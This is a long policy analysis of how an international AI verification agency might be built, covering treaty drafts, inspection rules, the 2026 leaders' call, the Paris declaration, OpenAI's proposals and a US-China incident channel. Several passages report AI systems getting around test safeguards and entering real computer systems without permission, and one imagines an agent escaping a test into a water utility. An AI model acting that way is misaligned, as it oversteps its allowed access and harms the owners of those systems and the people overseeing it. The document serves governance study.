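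The difference would matter most if one of the two great powers came under suspicion. Suppose US intelligence agencies believe that China is hiding a data centre with 2,000 H100s, and the United States requests a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Under the main draft, the Executive Council must approve the inspection by consensus, so China could block it. The United States would then have only its own intelligence and, as a last resort, sanctions or even a military strike, which the agreement allows. Under the companion draft, a majority of the council could approve the inspection over China's objection. China would then have to open the site within 24 hours, although it could still object to particular inspectors.

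Neither procedure is quick enough to guarantee catching a training run in progress. A government has five days to answer a formal question about compliance, and then one day to open a site. The 2,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ operations in about six days.

The history of arms inspection supports the companion draft on one point, that borrowed staff can make an inspection agency hard to trust. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Special Commission searched Iraq for forbidden weapons with staff mostly on loan from governments. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission to eavesdrop on Iraqi security services, as Iraq had long complained. Later that year the UN replaced it with a commission that employed its own staff. If an AI agency borrowed its testers from the American and British institutes, a Chinese company would have the same reason to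 distrust them. Hiring the testers permanently would reduce the problem but not remove it.

### Plans that leave more to national bodies

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes an AI agency that would share its work with national organisations. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published the plan while the Network was still only a commitment made in Seoul. States would first sign a broad convention on sharing the benefits of AI, reducing its risks and making decisions about it fairly. A safety protocol with four tiers of rules would follow. AI with a negligible global risk would face no common restrictions. AI with a manageable risk would require a licence, and only a joint international laboratory could develop AI with a higher but tolerable risk. Nobody could develop AI in the top tier until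 researchers had made it safer.

The protocol would create five bodies: a political council, a scientific commission, the laboratory, an adjudicator for disputes and the agency. The agency would write the licensing standards and accredit "national or other AI safety organizations" to license and audit companies. In countries without such an organisation, it would do this work itself. This resembles the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues, except that the agency would also monitor individual companies. Cass-Beggs and colleagues say the institutes' network could build consensus on policies and norms, but judge existing efforts insufficient for the worst cases. The British and American institutes might win accreditation for their technical skill, but neither could license anyone without a new law. Their testers would fit better on the scientific commission, which would use capability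 tests, among other evidence, to rate the risk of different kinds of model.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues say the five bodies could be new or adapted from existing ones. They also suggest leaving most of the bodies out of the convention so that negotiators can agree on it faster. This is an argument for using existing bodies, at least in the early years.

ControlAI, a campaign group, has favoured new institutions from the start. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, called for a multinational consortium to oversee advanced AI and a worldwide cap on training computation. In 2024 the group published *A Narrow Path*, a three-phase plan. In the first phase, countries would pass laws and set up institutions to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. The second would use international institutions to keep rivalry between states from undoing those measures, and the third would develop a science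 of AI that people can control. One of the proposed bodies, GUARD, seems closer to a joint laboratory than an inspectorate. One reader on LessWrong compared the plan to a Manhattan Project for intelligence with a ban on competitors. The plan's summary gives the existing institutes no role. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, was still arguing for a treaty in June 2026.

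| Proposal | New body | Who governs it | Funding | Part for national bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Coalition Technical Body | The United States and China, by consensus | Contributions from council members | Find chips, police research, supply inspectors |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | International Superintelligence Agency | A council of 15 and a conference of all parties | Contributions from all parties, on a scale based on the UN's | Find chips, police research |
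| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Agency, council, commission, laboratory, adjudicator | States, through the council; no voting rule | Not specified | Accredited organisations license and audit companies |
| *A Narrow Path* | International institutions, including GUARD | The summary does not specify | The summary does not specify | New national institutions come first |

### Reasons the drafters give, and reasons they leave unsaid

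None of these authors argues against building an agency from the institutes. They mostly don't discuss the option, so only some of the reasons for creating a new agency without them come directly from the authors.

The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft gives the most direct reason in a note. The IAEA was already more than a decade old when states negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they could give it the job of inspection. No such international body exists for AI, so the treaty has to create one. This is legally true because the Network cannot employ inspectors or sign agreements. It explains why the agency must be a new legal entity, but not where its staff and methods should come from.

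Scher and colleagues also argue against relying on tests of finished models. Once someone has trained a model that is dangerous to run, governments have to control its use everywhere as well as its training, which requires much more intrusive monitoring. They also reject leaving the matter to regulators or an international standards body, arguing that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI share human values. If they are right, an institute could test a superintelligent model competently and still have no good basis for approving it.

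Their third reason is that some chip owners would refuse to register voluntarily, and that the American and Chinese governments would each suspect the other of hiding chips. Miotti and Wasil similarly call AI companies' voluntary commitments insufficient. Neither paper applies the argument to the institutes, but it fits them well, because most can examine an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

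Two further reasons are inferences from the designs. First, the institutes have the wrong skills, since the technical body would mostly find chips, watch factories and establish what data centres are doing. Second, China would be less likely to trust an agency that grew out of the Network, because it is not a member.

The objection that institute staff owe allegiance to their own governments is weaker than it looks for the main MIRI draft, because that draft's inspectors are supposed to represent their governments. The United States could send people from CAISI to read training code at a Chinese site, and China could send its own specialists to an American one. Scher and colleagues do not suggest this, but their design would allow it. The objection is stronger for the companion draft, where inspectors work for the agency.

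### What a new agency would have to build

The institutes have trained staff, software, working relationships with developers and agreed methods for automated tests. The table compares these with the main jobs in the agreement.

| Job | Who would do it under the agreement | What the institutes could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Finding existing chips | Police and intelligence services | Almost nothing |
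| Tracking new chips from the factory | Technical body | Almost nothing |
| Checking what chips are doing | Inspectors, coordinated by the technical body | Little so far; Britain is exploring hardware verification |
| Approving training runs | American and Chinese inspectors | Engineers able to read training code |
| Policing research | National agencies, with American and Chinese auditors | Contacts among researchers, but no power to punish |
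| Testing models | Technical body | Staff, software and shared methods |

Speed is usually the best argument for building the agency from the institutes, but it applies to only part of this list. Scher and colleagues want inspectors at the largest data centres on the first day, which a new organisation with no staff could not provide. They propose that governments begin tracking chips and training inspectors before the agreement takes effect. The body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention also began this way, with a preparatory commission that spent four years recruiting and training people before the convention came into force in 1997. Borrowing the institutes' testers would not shorten the preparation for an AI agency much, because its first jobs are counting and guarding chips.

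The institutes would be more useful in the years before an agreement. MIRI does not expect governments to adopt its draft all at once. In the path it sketches, the United States and China would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels, tell each other about major training runs and exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems, including what those systems can do. Later they would test verification methods together and negotiate limits. CAISI is an obvious candidate to measure the capabilities of American systems for those reports. Neither side could fully check the other's results, but both would at least learn how to compare them.

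Much of the institutes' present work would disappear once an agreement took effect. They work mainly on unreleased frontier models, and a ban on training above 10²⁴ operations would end the supply of new ones. Early access to these models is perhaps what a new agency would take longest to acquire through developers' goodwill, but it would lose most of its value. The technical body would not need goodwill, since developers would have to give it copies of any model trained under its supervision.

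The new agency would still have to test models, but for a different purpose, which is to check whether the agreement's limits are in the right place. If models trained with 10²³ operations began to do what had recently taken 10²⁴, the technical body would know that restricted research was continuing somewhere or that permitted research was moving faster than expected, and it could lower the thresholds. In an emergency, its director could lower them immediately for 30 days, after which the Executive Council would have to agree. The technical body would also retest old models, because new prompting methods can get better results from an unchanged model. Much of the institutes' expertise is in eliciting a model's best performance, and the Network has already published guidance on it, so a new agency that ignored this work would have to repeat it.

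Existing models have also become a bigger problem than the drafters assumed. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, these models did not clearly seem able to advance superintelligence much just by being run, so the agency could focus on preventing new training. They warned that this would change if governments waited. By November 2026 METR was reporting rapid improvement in the abilities that help models do AI research. An agency founded now would have to find out which existing models could do such research and then monitor their use. Scher and colleagues expect monitoring use to be much harder than checking for new training, and perhaps impossible if models improve enough. The institutes have no special experience monitoring use inside data centres, but they could help decide which models need it.

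## Have governments or AI companies taken up the idea?

Governments have taken up the idea of an international AI institution but have not adopted any of the detailed designs. Large groups of leaders have at most suggested exploring one, and they have not offered their own institutes as its starting point. OpenAI has suggested that the institutes do more, including work close to verification, but it wants the United States to lead.

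### The leaders' call

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal on 21 September 2026, the week leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. The official text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), fits on a page. Its signatories were worried by recent cases in which AI systems had got around the safeguards on a test and entered real computer systems without permission. Anthropic alone had disclosed four such cases by 9 September. The leaders made three requests:

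- **Companies** should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can obtain expertise and trusted evaluation.
- **UN member states** should build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

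The first request is a little odd, because a company can promise to test its models but only a legislature can make testing mandatory. A government that signed without having such a law would have to pass one.

The third request is worded cautiously. An institution that enables verification would not need inspectors of its own. It could publish methods, or give governments a secure place to compare evidence, and leave the checking to them. The IAEA, by contrast, sends its own people into nuclear plants. The leaders may have chosen the looser wording because they disagreed about inspections, or because it would attract more signatures.

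Convening states is also a milder response to a dangerous model than the Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues. That treaty would oblige a government to pause a model's development if the institutes found it dangerous. Somebody would still have to establish that a model had crossed one of the leaders' thresholds, and the institutes are the obvious candidates because those thresholds are based on capability, not computation. Yet the leaders mention neither the institutes nor the Network. They may have meant to include the Network among the "existing international mechanisms", but the phrase fits at least as well two bodies that the General Assembly set up in August 2025: a scientific panel of forty experts who assess research on AI, and a regular dialogue among governments. Neither tests models, and both deal only with non-military AI.

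Of the academic designs, the call is closest to the Advanced AI Governance Organization that Ho and colleagues sketched in 2023, which also left the level of monitoring open. The leaders addressed all UN member states, so they presumably had a much wider membership in mind than Belfield, whose agency would probably consist of American allies. The leaders did not say who would pay, how members would vote or whether the institution would need a treaty.

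Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries supported the call at its launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Ursula von der Leyen also signed for the European Commission. The number of countries had risen to 21 by the next day and, according to press reports, was above 30 by mid-October. Most of the first signatories were European, but they also included Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates.

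The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Almost every frontier AI company is based in one of those six countries. Even if the first signatories had founded an institution and agreed on excellent standards, its inspectors would have had few frontier developers to visit.

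The Network was also split. Five of its ten members (Australia, Canada, the European Commission, Kenya and Singapore) were among the first signatories. The other five were France, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States, and two of them have the institutes with the best record of access to unreleased models. An institution that drew its testers only from the first signatories would have started without the most experienced ones. In his reply to the call, Komaitis would have preferred to strengthen many national centres.

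### The Paris declaration

Seven weeks later President Emmanuel Macron brought three of the absent governments into a related agreement, which the Élysée published as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The version on Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine governments that signed on 9 November: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google, Meta and xAI are not on the list, nor are the American, Chinese and Indian governments.

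Britain, France and Japan did not join the September call by signing in Paris. The Paris signatories credit that call with helping to lay the groundwork for cooperation, but they do not repeat its suggestion of a new institution. Instead, they declare that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Governments that want a strong agency could accept that statement, since even the IAEA depends on national authorities, but so could governments that want no agency.

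The declaration's signatories recognise that existing networks, including NAAIMES, can make evaluation methods and results more comparable and more accessible to countries in different regions. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, and to create a shared public repository that could hold testing protocols and results. These commitments are firmer than the NAAIMES mission statement, under which members share results "as appropriate". But the promise to publish covers only non-sensitive findings, so a government could still withhold the results that a rival would most want to see, such as how much a model helps with making a chemical weapon.

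In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version of the statement adds verification to that list. Somebody probably added the word as more countries joined, because the Canadian page names only six governments, without Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and describes the statement as still changing. Neither version defines verification or assigns it to anyone.

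The signatories do commit to strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised, with oversight by those authorities and evaluation by independent outsiders. This is the national half of the certification scheme that Trager and colleagues designed, without the international body that would audit the authorities. A government could comply formally while setting weak standards, and the other signatories would have no procedure for objecting. Because authorities can recognise existing standards, small countries could adopt, for example, the British ones. This option would also allow a limited form of the mutual recognition that The Future Society recommended in 2024.

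Developers promised to disclose what their models can do and the risks they know about. They also promised mechanisms for shutting a model down, even during training or internal use. Many of their other promises are qualified, such as support for outside evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks teeth (Stanciuc 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). That seems fair, since the signatories agreed on no deadlines or penalties and named nobody to test whether a company's shutdown mechanism works. A national AI safety institute could run those tests if the company gave it access.

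Three days after the Paris meeting, Britain and Norway signed a smaller agreement. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ministers say they will explore closer work between the British institute and AI Norway, including shared practices for testing models and exchanges about the risks of advanced AI. Norway, one of the two countries behind the September call, does not belong to the Network, so the agreement gives it a direct link to the Network's coordinator. The ministers also want governance that is more "complementary and interoperable" across borders. Like the Network's founding statement, the agreement is not legally binding.

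### OpenAI's proposals

In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed something much closer to an inspectorate. They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for efforts to build superintelligence. Under their proposal, an international authority would inspect systems above some threshold of capability or computing power, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they used their models. Companies could begin by voluntarily following rules that such an agency might later impose, and individual countries could then put those rules into law. The British institute did not yet exist, so they could not have proposed building the agency from it.

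Three years later, OpenAI's plans were mostly about American law. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, recommends making CAISI permanent by statute, funding it, giving it access to classified computers, and having its director report to a cabinet member. Once CAISI had enough staff, Congress would require developers to submit their most capable models to it before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. The developer would make that decision, publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

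The plan also sets a deadline for each evaluation, and a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed the deadline. Suppose the law allowed 30 days, each evaluation took 20, and CAISI could run two at a time. If four companies submitted models on the same day, CAISI would finish the first two evaluations on day 20 and be halfway through the others on day 30, when their developers could release the models. An understaffed institute would miss deadlines when several companies were racing each other, which is when the evaluations would matter most.

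CAISI would also certify private organisations to assess the leading developers periodically. Auditors would follow common standards so that countries could use one another's audits. OpenAI wants these assessments to track recursive self-improvement in particular, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

OpenAI's passage on international cooperation gives the institutes a larger role than any of the leaders' texts do. It proposes that democratic countries work together on compatible rules, trusted channels and responses to serious incidents, and that the network of institutes help build a shared technical understanding. OpenAI suggests that the network could, over time, supply the methods and expertise governments need "to assess whether agreed safeguards are being implemented effectively". That would be verification as Harack and colleagues define it, at least if states have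 accepted the safeguards. However, OpenAI describes a network with no inspectors of its own and no right of entry. The passage is addressed to democracies, and the same document recommends tighter export controls to preserve the American lead in computing. Belfield would use access to chips to reward countries that join an agency and obey its rules, whereas OpenAI treats the lead in chips as valuable in itself, so a rival would gain nothing by accepting checks.

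By September OpenAI was more willing to discuss slowing down. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), supported compatible international approaches to measuring capabilities and to deciding when and how development should slow or stop. He also wrote that independent verification and democratically accountable standards should replace a system in which the leading laboratories largely set their own rules, but he meant checks on companies under national law. He argued that the United States needed credible standards at home before it could lead abroad.

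OpenAI published *Building standards for the next phase of AI* twelve days later, shortly before Altman was due to address the UN. Curi (2026), in *OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks*, reported that the release also followed talks between the United States and China. The proposal's two main parts are a mechanism to help national and international standards complement each other, and a set of common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents, so that governments can act together. Verification is not among its main headings. Press reports described the mechanism as resting on ten national institutes under American leadership, and Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, described the result as a coalition.

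The Network also has ten members, and it already has common methods and a British coordinator. OpenAI would in effect be asking the Network to do more and the United States to take the lead again. CAISI would struggle to persuade nine other institutes to adopt its measurements if the administration did not let it publish its findings. American leadership could also make the results harder for China to accept, though OpenAI would presumably answer that a standard without American backing would bind very few leading developers.

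| Text | Checks on companies | Checks on states | Part for the institutes | New body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' call, September 2026 | Mandatory testing and independent evaluation | An institution would "enable" them | Not mentioned | To explore |
| Paris declaration, November 2026 | National oversight and outside evaluation | None, though the Dutch version lists verification as a priority | Comparable methods and results, through the Network | A possible mechanism for incidents |
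| OpenAI, June 2026 | Mandatory CAISI tests without a veto; certified assessors | The network could in time help governments assess agreed safeguards | Large, especially for CAISI | None in its plan for cooperation |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Common measurements and incident reports | Not a main heading | Reportedly the foundation | A mechanism to align standards |

### The same model under each text

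A company in Ardenia, the invented country from earlier, finishes a model that can complete 60 per cent of an agreed set of cyberattack tasks. Governments have set the threshold for concern at 50 per cent.

If Ardenia had copied OpenAI's June plan, its institute would test the model before release and might recommend stronger filters. The company could release the model unchanged, as long as it published the findings and its reasons. If Ardenia had signed only the Paris declaration, the company would disclose the risk and the institute would publish a standard summary, probably without the tasks. Other signatories might learn of the risk early through a warning system, if they had built one by then.

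The institution proposed in the leaders' call would convene the member states. Ardenia's neighbours would ask for a pause. Ardenia might promise to consider it, and would break no rule if it then did nothing. The meeting would still have some value, because governments that had heard the same evidence on the same day could coordinate their own measures, such as patching vulnerable systems or keeping the model off their markets.

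The researchers' designs would put more pressure on Ardenia. It could lose its certificate and its export markets under Trager and colleagues' scheme, or be required to pause the model under Scholefield and colleagues' treaty.

If Ardenia's defence ministry had trained the model in secret, the company would have nothing to disclose, the institute would have nothing to test, and nobody would convene the states. Most of the procedures in OpenAI's plans and the Paris declaration start when a developer or its government comes forward. OpenAI's June plan and the declaration would also protect whistleblowers, but anyone who reported this model would probably be reporting it to the government that had hidden it. Only the leaders' two words about verification could lead to outside checks on such a model, and only if the negotiators chose to include military systems.

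### Washington, Beijing, London and the United Nations

The United States is the main obstacle to the kind of institution proposed in the September call. At the Security Council's meeting on AI on 23 September, it warned against a drift "toward global governance". A year earlier, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, had already told the Council that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" over AI. Most of the leading developers are based in the United States, so a verification agency would have little to verify without its participation.

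The objection need not extend to every use of the institutes. American officials have stayed in the Network, which they see as a way to spread American practices, and have been willing to deal with China directly, including on AI incidents. OpenAI's September plan, which calls for national standards and a group of institutes under American leadership, looks designed for this attitude. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, likewise presented it as a request to Washington. An administration that would never accept a UN inspectorate might therefore accept this plan. But a body designed to suit Washington would be a poor judge of whether Washington was keeping its own promises.

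China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai. These proposals emphasize development and poorer countries' access to AI more than checking compliance. The Chinese government has not published a plan to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres, so its support for an institution is weak evidence that it would accept a verification agency.

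Britain has the most experienced institute outside the United States. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, Stanciuc reported. The G20 is a sensible place to try because all six of the major countries that were absent from the leaders' call belong to it.

There is also a precedent from the G20's London summit in April 2009, during the financial crisis. Leaders turned the Financial Stability Forum, a loose group of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, into the Financial Stability Board, with more members, a stronger mandate and a larger permanent staff. This needed no treaty because the Bank for International Settlements in Basel already hosted the Forum's secretariat and continued to host the Board's. Members review one another's rules and publish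 the results. A G20 decision could similarly give the Network a permanent office and perhaps something like the audits of national regulators that Trager and colleagues propose.

The Board, however, cannot enter a bank or punish a country, and it works by consensus. Governments accepted its reviews partly because they had just seen one country's bad loans damage banks in other countries. A government that believed it was winning a race in AI would have less reason to accept similar reviews. The G20 also works by consensus, so Burnham would still face the American objection in the negotiations.

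The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, supported an AI agency inspired by the IAEA in June 2023, but he added that only member states could create one. In September 2024 an advisory body he had appointed concluded that states did not yet need such an agency, though they might want an institution with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious. In November 2026 Guterres called for a framework within a year. His term ends on 31 December, so most of the work would fall to his successor.

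A year is short by the standards of arms control. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency to the General Assembly in December 1953, and the IAEA's Statute came into force more than three and a half years later, in July 1957. But a framework can contain very little. States could produce a list of shared principles within a year and leave verification to later protocols, as Maas and Villalobos recommend.

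### Waiting for a crisis

In March 2026 Chatham House, a London think tank, argued that rapid progress may require a crisis. Events in the following months fit that argument reasonably well. The leaders behind the September call cited models that had broken into real systems. Those incidents did limited damage and led to an appeal to explore an institution, and a more damaging incident might lead to its creation.

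The history of nuclear power supports part of this. States promised to share information soon after a crisis but took years to accept more intrusive checks, even though the IAEA already existed to carry them out. Five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, states adopted a convention that obliges them to notify others of an accident whose fallout could cross borders. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, under which countries report to one another on how they regulate their power stations, followed only in 1994 and provides for no inspections. After Iraq's secret weapons programme was discovered in 1991, the IAEA needed six years to agree on the Additional Protocol.

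The IAEA also mattered after Chernobyl, because it could convene the negotiators at once and the convention gave it the job of passing on notifications. Governments would have no equivalent after an AI disaster, so they would have to found a body during the emergency or give the work to an existing one. They took the second course in the financial crisis, when leaders with ten years' experience of the Financial Stability Forum enlarged it into the Financial Stability Board within months of the worst of the crisis. Having a body ready for an emergency is a better reason to strengthen the Network now than the hope that it will gradually become an inspectorate. Few members want an inspectorate today, but all of them might want something within weeks of a disaster.

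A crisis could also make agreement harder. If a model from one country damaged another's power grid, the victim might not believe it was an accident and would probably be less willing to let the other country's testers near its own systems. Governments may also put their own interests first. The White House did so in September, even without a disaster, when the British institute went 17 days without new American models. A model that had escaped human control might also do harm that no later agreement could repair, which is why MIRI wants a treaty before anything goes badly wrong.

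The lesson from Chernobyl is that states are most likely to agree first on reporting incidents, and they could prepare for that without settling the arguments about inspections. The Paris signatories made a start by committing to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, and they recognised the value of aligning how they classify incidents. They only saw value in exploring whether a joint mechanism to handle the reports would help.

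## Who would be a member, and could both the United States and China join?

The Network's ten members are the United States, several of its allies and a few partners such as Kenya and Singapore. China has never been a member. Its absence does little harm while members only compare test methods, but a limit on frontier AI would achieve very little unless it bound both countries. An agency that grew out of the institutes would therefore start without a country it needs for its most important job, verifying such a limit. The United States and China each see the other as the problem, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

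*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a technical paper on monitoring data centres, quotes US Vice President Vance's answer to a question about pausing dangerous AI development. He said he did not know, partly because China might not pause too.

Verification could make a mutual slowdown worth signing even for a government that thinks its rival will probably cheat, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the government values a mutual slowdown at 4 points, would lose 10 if it slowed down while its rival secretly carried on, and puts the chance of cheating at 60 per cent. Without inspections, the agreement is worth 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 10 = −4.4 points, so the government should refuse. If inspectors would catch three cheats out of four, early enough for the government to resume its own work without loss, the agreement is worth 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 0.25 × 10 = 0.1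 points, which is just enough to sign. The rival government faces the same calculation, so inspectors must be able to work in both countries.

### Three groups that could write standards

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* gives the fullest comparison of possible memberships, but for writing standards, which is easier than verification. Published in September 2024, two months before the Network first met, it rates three groups of countries on responsiveness (how quickly they could write and revise a standard), legitimacy (how widely others would trust it) and technical expertise.

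| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All countries, through existing standards bodies | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for working out how a model reaches its answers |

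The eleven signatories of the Seoul Declaration, issued at the May 2024 AI summit, match the Network's members, except that Germany and Italy signed in their own right and Kenya did not. These governments broadly agree with one another, so they could work fast. Their standards might also spread to other countries, as EU rules often do when foreign companies find it simplest to follow them everywhere. But most institutes would need a wider mandate and more staff, and China might reject the results as the work of a rich countries' club.

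In the second group, the institutes would negotiate with their closest Chinese equivalent. China might not want to join a forum full of American allies, in which case the American institute could negotiate with the Chinese body alone. That would leave out most of the world, as well as companies and campaigners. According to the paper, the main obstacle is likely to be American suspicion, because the Chinese government has a record of trying to manipulate international organisations.

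The third group already exists as a joint committee on AI run by two private standards organisations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission. In 2024 it had 39 participating and 26 observing countries. Each country can have only one representative in ISO, usually its national standards body, so the institutes could do little more than advise. Committees like this typically revise a standard every five years. Most of their delegates lack deep knowledge of AI and rely on domestic experts, which gives companies a chance to influence the standards.

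The groups could work side by side. The Seoul signatories might agree on a threshold among themselves and then submit it to the ISO committee.

### Applying the ratings to verification

Low legitimacy would severely weaken a verification agency, because it can inspect only countries that have agreed to verification. It is a smaller problem for a group that writes standards, since countries can adopt standards they had no part in writing. The secretariat that Adan and colleagues proposed, with permanent seats probably for the American and British institutes, would make China even less likely to sign.

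The broadest group's low score for expertise matters less, because it reflects who attends standards committees, and a verification agency can hire its own staff. The IAEA employs capable inspectors even though most of its roughly 180 members have no nuclear power station. Broad membership may suit verification better than it suits standards, provided that somebody pays for the staff.

A verification agency has to update its rules, and it must also be able to send inspectors to a site when a member objects. A body run by the United States and China alone could be quick to set up but unable to act against either of them. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues at MIRI has this weakness because either government can block a challenge inspection. If the other Seoul signatories joined and the members voted by majority, China would lose nearly every vote.

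The ratings also leave out whether the people doing the work have a stake in the result. This matters more for inspections than for published standards, which any engineer can read and criticise. An inspector's finding may rest on evidence that nobody else can see, so other governments have to ask who employs the inspector.

The 2024 judgement that the United States and China would find incident plans easier to agree on than safety thresholds has held up well. In *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), written for New York University's Center on International Cooperation, Joris de Mooij found AI diplomacy moving on three scales in September 2026: coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow US–China deal on incidents, and the UN's universal processes. These scales correspond closely to the three groups. The Chinese government is working on two of them at once, since its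 foreign ministry wants the UN at the centre of AI governance and is also ready to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

### China's counterpart to the institutes

In 2024 China had no AI safety institute. The standards paper named two organisations that did some of the work of one: the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the industry ministry, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit laboratory. CAICT was already working on standards for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and "content security", and on draft tests that a generative model would have to pass before registration. The paper also mentioned rumours that China might create something closer to an institute.

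In February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) and presented it abroad as China's counterpart to national AI safety institutes. The coalition includes Tsinghua University, CAICT, the Beijing Academy and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. At its launch, CnAISDA had a prominent role in speaking for China in international discussions, but the laboratories belonged to its members and it had no testing staff of its own comparable to the British institute's.

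The power over companies belongs to a different body, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet. It can keep a chatbot off the public market until the developer files a security assessment, much of which concerns whether the model's answers contain forbidden content. The British and American institutes lack this legal power, but the Chinese regulator has used it largely for a purpose they don't share.

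This division creates a practical problem for bringing China into the Network. Inviting CnAISDA would bring in well-informed scientists who could not make commitments for the state. The non-voting associate membership that Adan and colleagues proposed would suit CnAISDA. Verification, however, would require a body that can order Chinese companies to admit inspectors, which CnAISDA cannot do. CAISI has the same limitation in the United States.

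### The arrangement on AI incidents

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings describes the meeting as a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says China treated the talks largely as a way to steady the wider relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, while the United States saw them as a specialised channel for managing risks. In Lima that November, the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. An article from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, says more than two years passed without another official conversation on AI.

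President Trump and President Xi revived the idea at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* ranks the new dialogue among the summit's most important results, but warns that disputes over chips and military uses leave any safety talks open to suspicion. After US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng on 20 September, the two countries agreed to continue talks and proposed notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, as Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

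Xi's state visit to Washington a few days later produced the formal agreement. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) lists two commitments: a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House version refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). During the visit, the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

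By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent expected the American side to bring up pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over important decisions, but China's public summary listed neither. On 24 November *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri in Caixin, still described the dialogue as due that month. Abiri wanted the two sides to move on to discussing what developers must do before they release a system.

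If an AI agent belonging to a Chinese company escaped a test and got into the control system of an American water utility, Beijing could use the channel to tell Washington within an hour that it was an accident and to name the internet addresses the agent was using. The utility could then block those addresses, and American officials would have less reason to treat the intrusion as an attack. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, warns that such an accident could be mistaken for an attack while the two countries lack shared criteria for sending alerts and a common understanding of how to respond.

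The channel would be useful in that case, but it isn't verification, because it depends on a government knowing about the incident and choosing to report it. Neither side gains a right to ask what the other is training, and a secret project that had no incidents would never trigger an alert.

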